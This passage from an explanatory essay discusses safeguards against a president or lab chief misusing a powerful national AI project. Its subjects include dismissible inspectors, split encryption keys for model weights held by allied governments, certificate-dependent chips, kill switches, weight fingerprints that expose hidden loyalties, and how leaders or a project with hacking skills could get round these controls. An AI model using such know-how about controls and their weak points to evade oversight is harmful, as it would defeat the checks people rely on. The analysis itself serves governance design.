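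A useful test of a safeguard is whether the person in charge could cancel it with an order. A president might be able to dismiss a board member, close a complaints office or have engineers retrain a model that refuses to break the law. The president would find it much harder to cancel a switch in Canada or a rival company's AI, because someone else controls them.

Even a legal ban may not stop a president from cancelling a safeguard. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A president could dismiss Hastings-Woodhouse's special inspector general in the same way.

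Harris and Harris would even weaken an existing safeguard, Congress's control over the budget. They want "no-year" funding, which stays available until spent, so that annual budget fights can't interrupt the work. They acknowledge that this would reduce Congress's control. If the project later ignored its charter, Congress might already have given it several years of money.

Safeguards that a leader can cancel are still useful. Forethought argues that removing easy opportunities could prevent most attempts to seize power, even if a determined leader could get round the rules. Cancelling a safeguard also takes time and may alert people, because acts such as dismissing an inspector general are public.

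Safeguards that others hold can fail too. A project with superhuman hacking skills might break into an ally's systems, and a president might threaten the ally until it gave in. Allies also have more bargaining power before a project succeeds, when it still needs their chips and researchers. Britain's loss of its veto over the atomic bomb suggests that allies would have to get their switches and keys installed at the start.

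### Splitting the keys

MacAskill suggests encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and giving each founding member part of the key. The key could be divided using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government gets a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two points determine the line. A more complicated curve can require more points, so that any eight of nine governments could unlock the model, while seven would learn nothing about the key.

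The number of governments that must agree matters a great deal. Suppose a president makes an improper request, and each of the other eight founders has an independent 50% chance of giving in. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a proper request. With these invented figures, the results are:

| Governments that must agree, including the US | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
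|---|---|---|
| Six of nine | 36% | Less than 0.1% |
| Seven of nine | 14% | 0.6% |
| Eight of nine | 4% | 6% |
| All nine | 0.4% | 34% |

Competing labs restrain a president much less, because one willing lab is enough, whereas here most of the other governments have to agree.

The calculation is too optimistic if one threat can frighten several allies at once. Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies depend on it for defence against China, so they might all give in together. Congress could also give some of the keys to leaders of both parties or to a court. These keyholders wouldn't depend on American protection, but the president's police could reach them more easily than a safe in Ottawa.

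Splitting the keys would let the governments refuse to unlock a model, but they couldn't easily take back one that was already running, because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Two kinds of chip that Belfield describes might help. One would need a fresh digital certificate at regular intervals and would slow down or stop without it. The other wouldn't begin a training run until every party had approved it, so the project couldn't secretly train a replacement model without split keys.

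Belfield suggests these chips mainly to make smuggled hardware useless. Using them to restrain the US government would be a much bigger political step, and the technology was immature when these plans appeared. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown were years away. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more hopeful estimate that about 18 months of concentrated work could produce convincing prototypes of chips that enforce agreed rules.

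American security officials would also have objections. Specialists told Harris and Harris that if the project spread its computers across several sites, spies could attack the links between them, and MacAskill proposes spreading them across several countries. He also thinks the United States might reject kill switches controlled by other countries, and offers a milder version in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would slow an abusive American project but not stop it, because the United States would keep its own chips.

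A key holder who is willing to refuse still needs to know when to do so. A foreign government that approves a training run learns little about what the finished model will do, and it may not care much if a president uses the model only against Americans. Split keys therefore work best if the key holders also have inspectors inside the project.

### Using the same safeguards in private labs

A president may be able to dismiss a federal inspector, but a lab's chief executive can't. The inspector and board that Hastings-Woodhouse designed for a government project would therefore be more independent if they oversaw a private lab instead. A president could still misuse them to bully the lab, so they would need the same protection from dismissal.

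Splitting the key to the most dangerous models between a lab, a regulator and an independent body could restrain both company and government leaders. A chief executive couldn't secretly use one of these models, and a president who took control of the regulator still couldn't unlock one. Forethought similarly proposes that companies require several people to approve any use of a model without its usual restrictions.

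Digital fingerprints would be easier to introduce. Soon after training, engineers would calculate a short code from the model's weights and store copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone later altered the model, its code would no longer match the stored copies. This would expose a loyalty added after the audit, but not one present from the beginning.

Some safeguards depend on having private labs. Buying military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, offers little protection if those suppliers all design their weapons with the same project's AI. Forethought also favors contracts that let either the company or the government veto an especially dangerous use, because the government can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone. The government can still punish a company for insisting on its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but a state-owned lab would have no separate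 terms to insist on.

Rules about when to stop training are the main exception, because competition makes them harder for private labs to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set a limit without worrying that a less careful rival would ignore it, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to relax its safeguards if such a rival was overtaking it. A regulator could remove much of the competitive pressure by applying the same limit to every lab, as long as the president couldn't quietly exempt a favoured lab.
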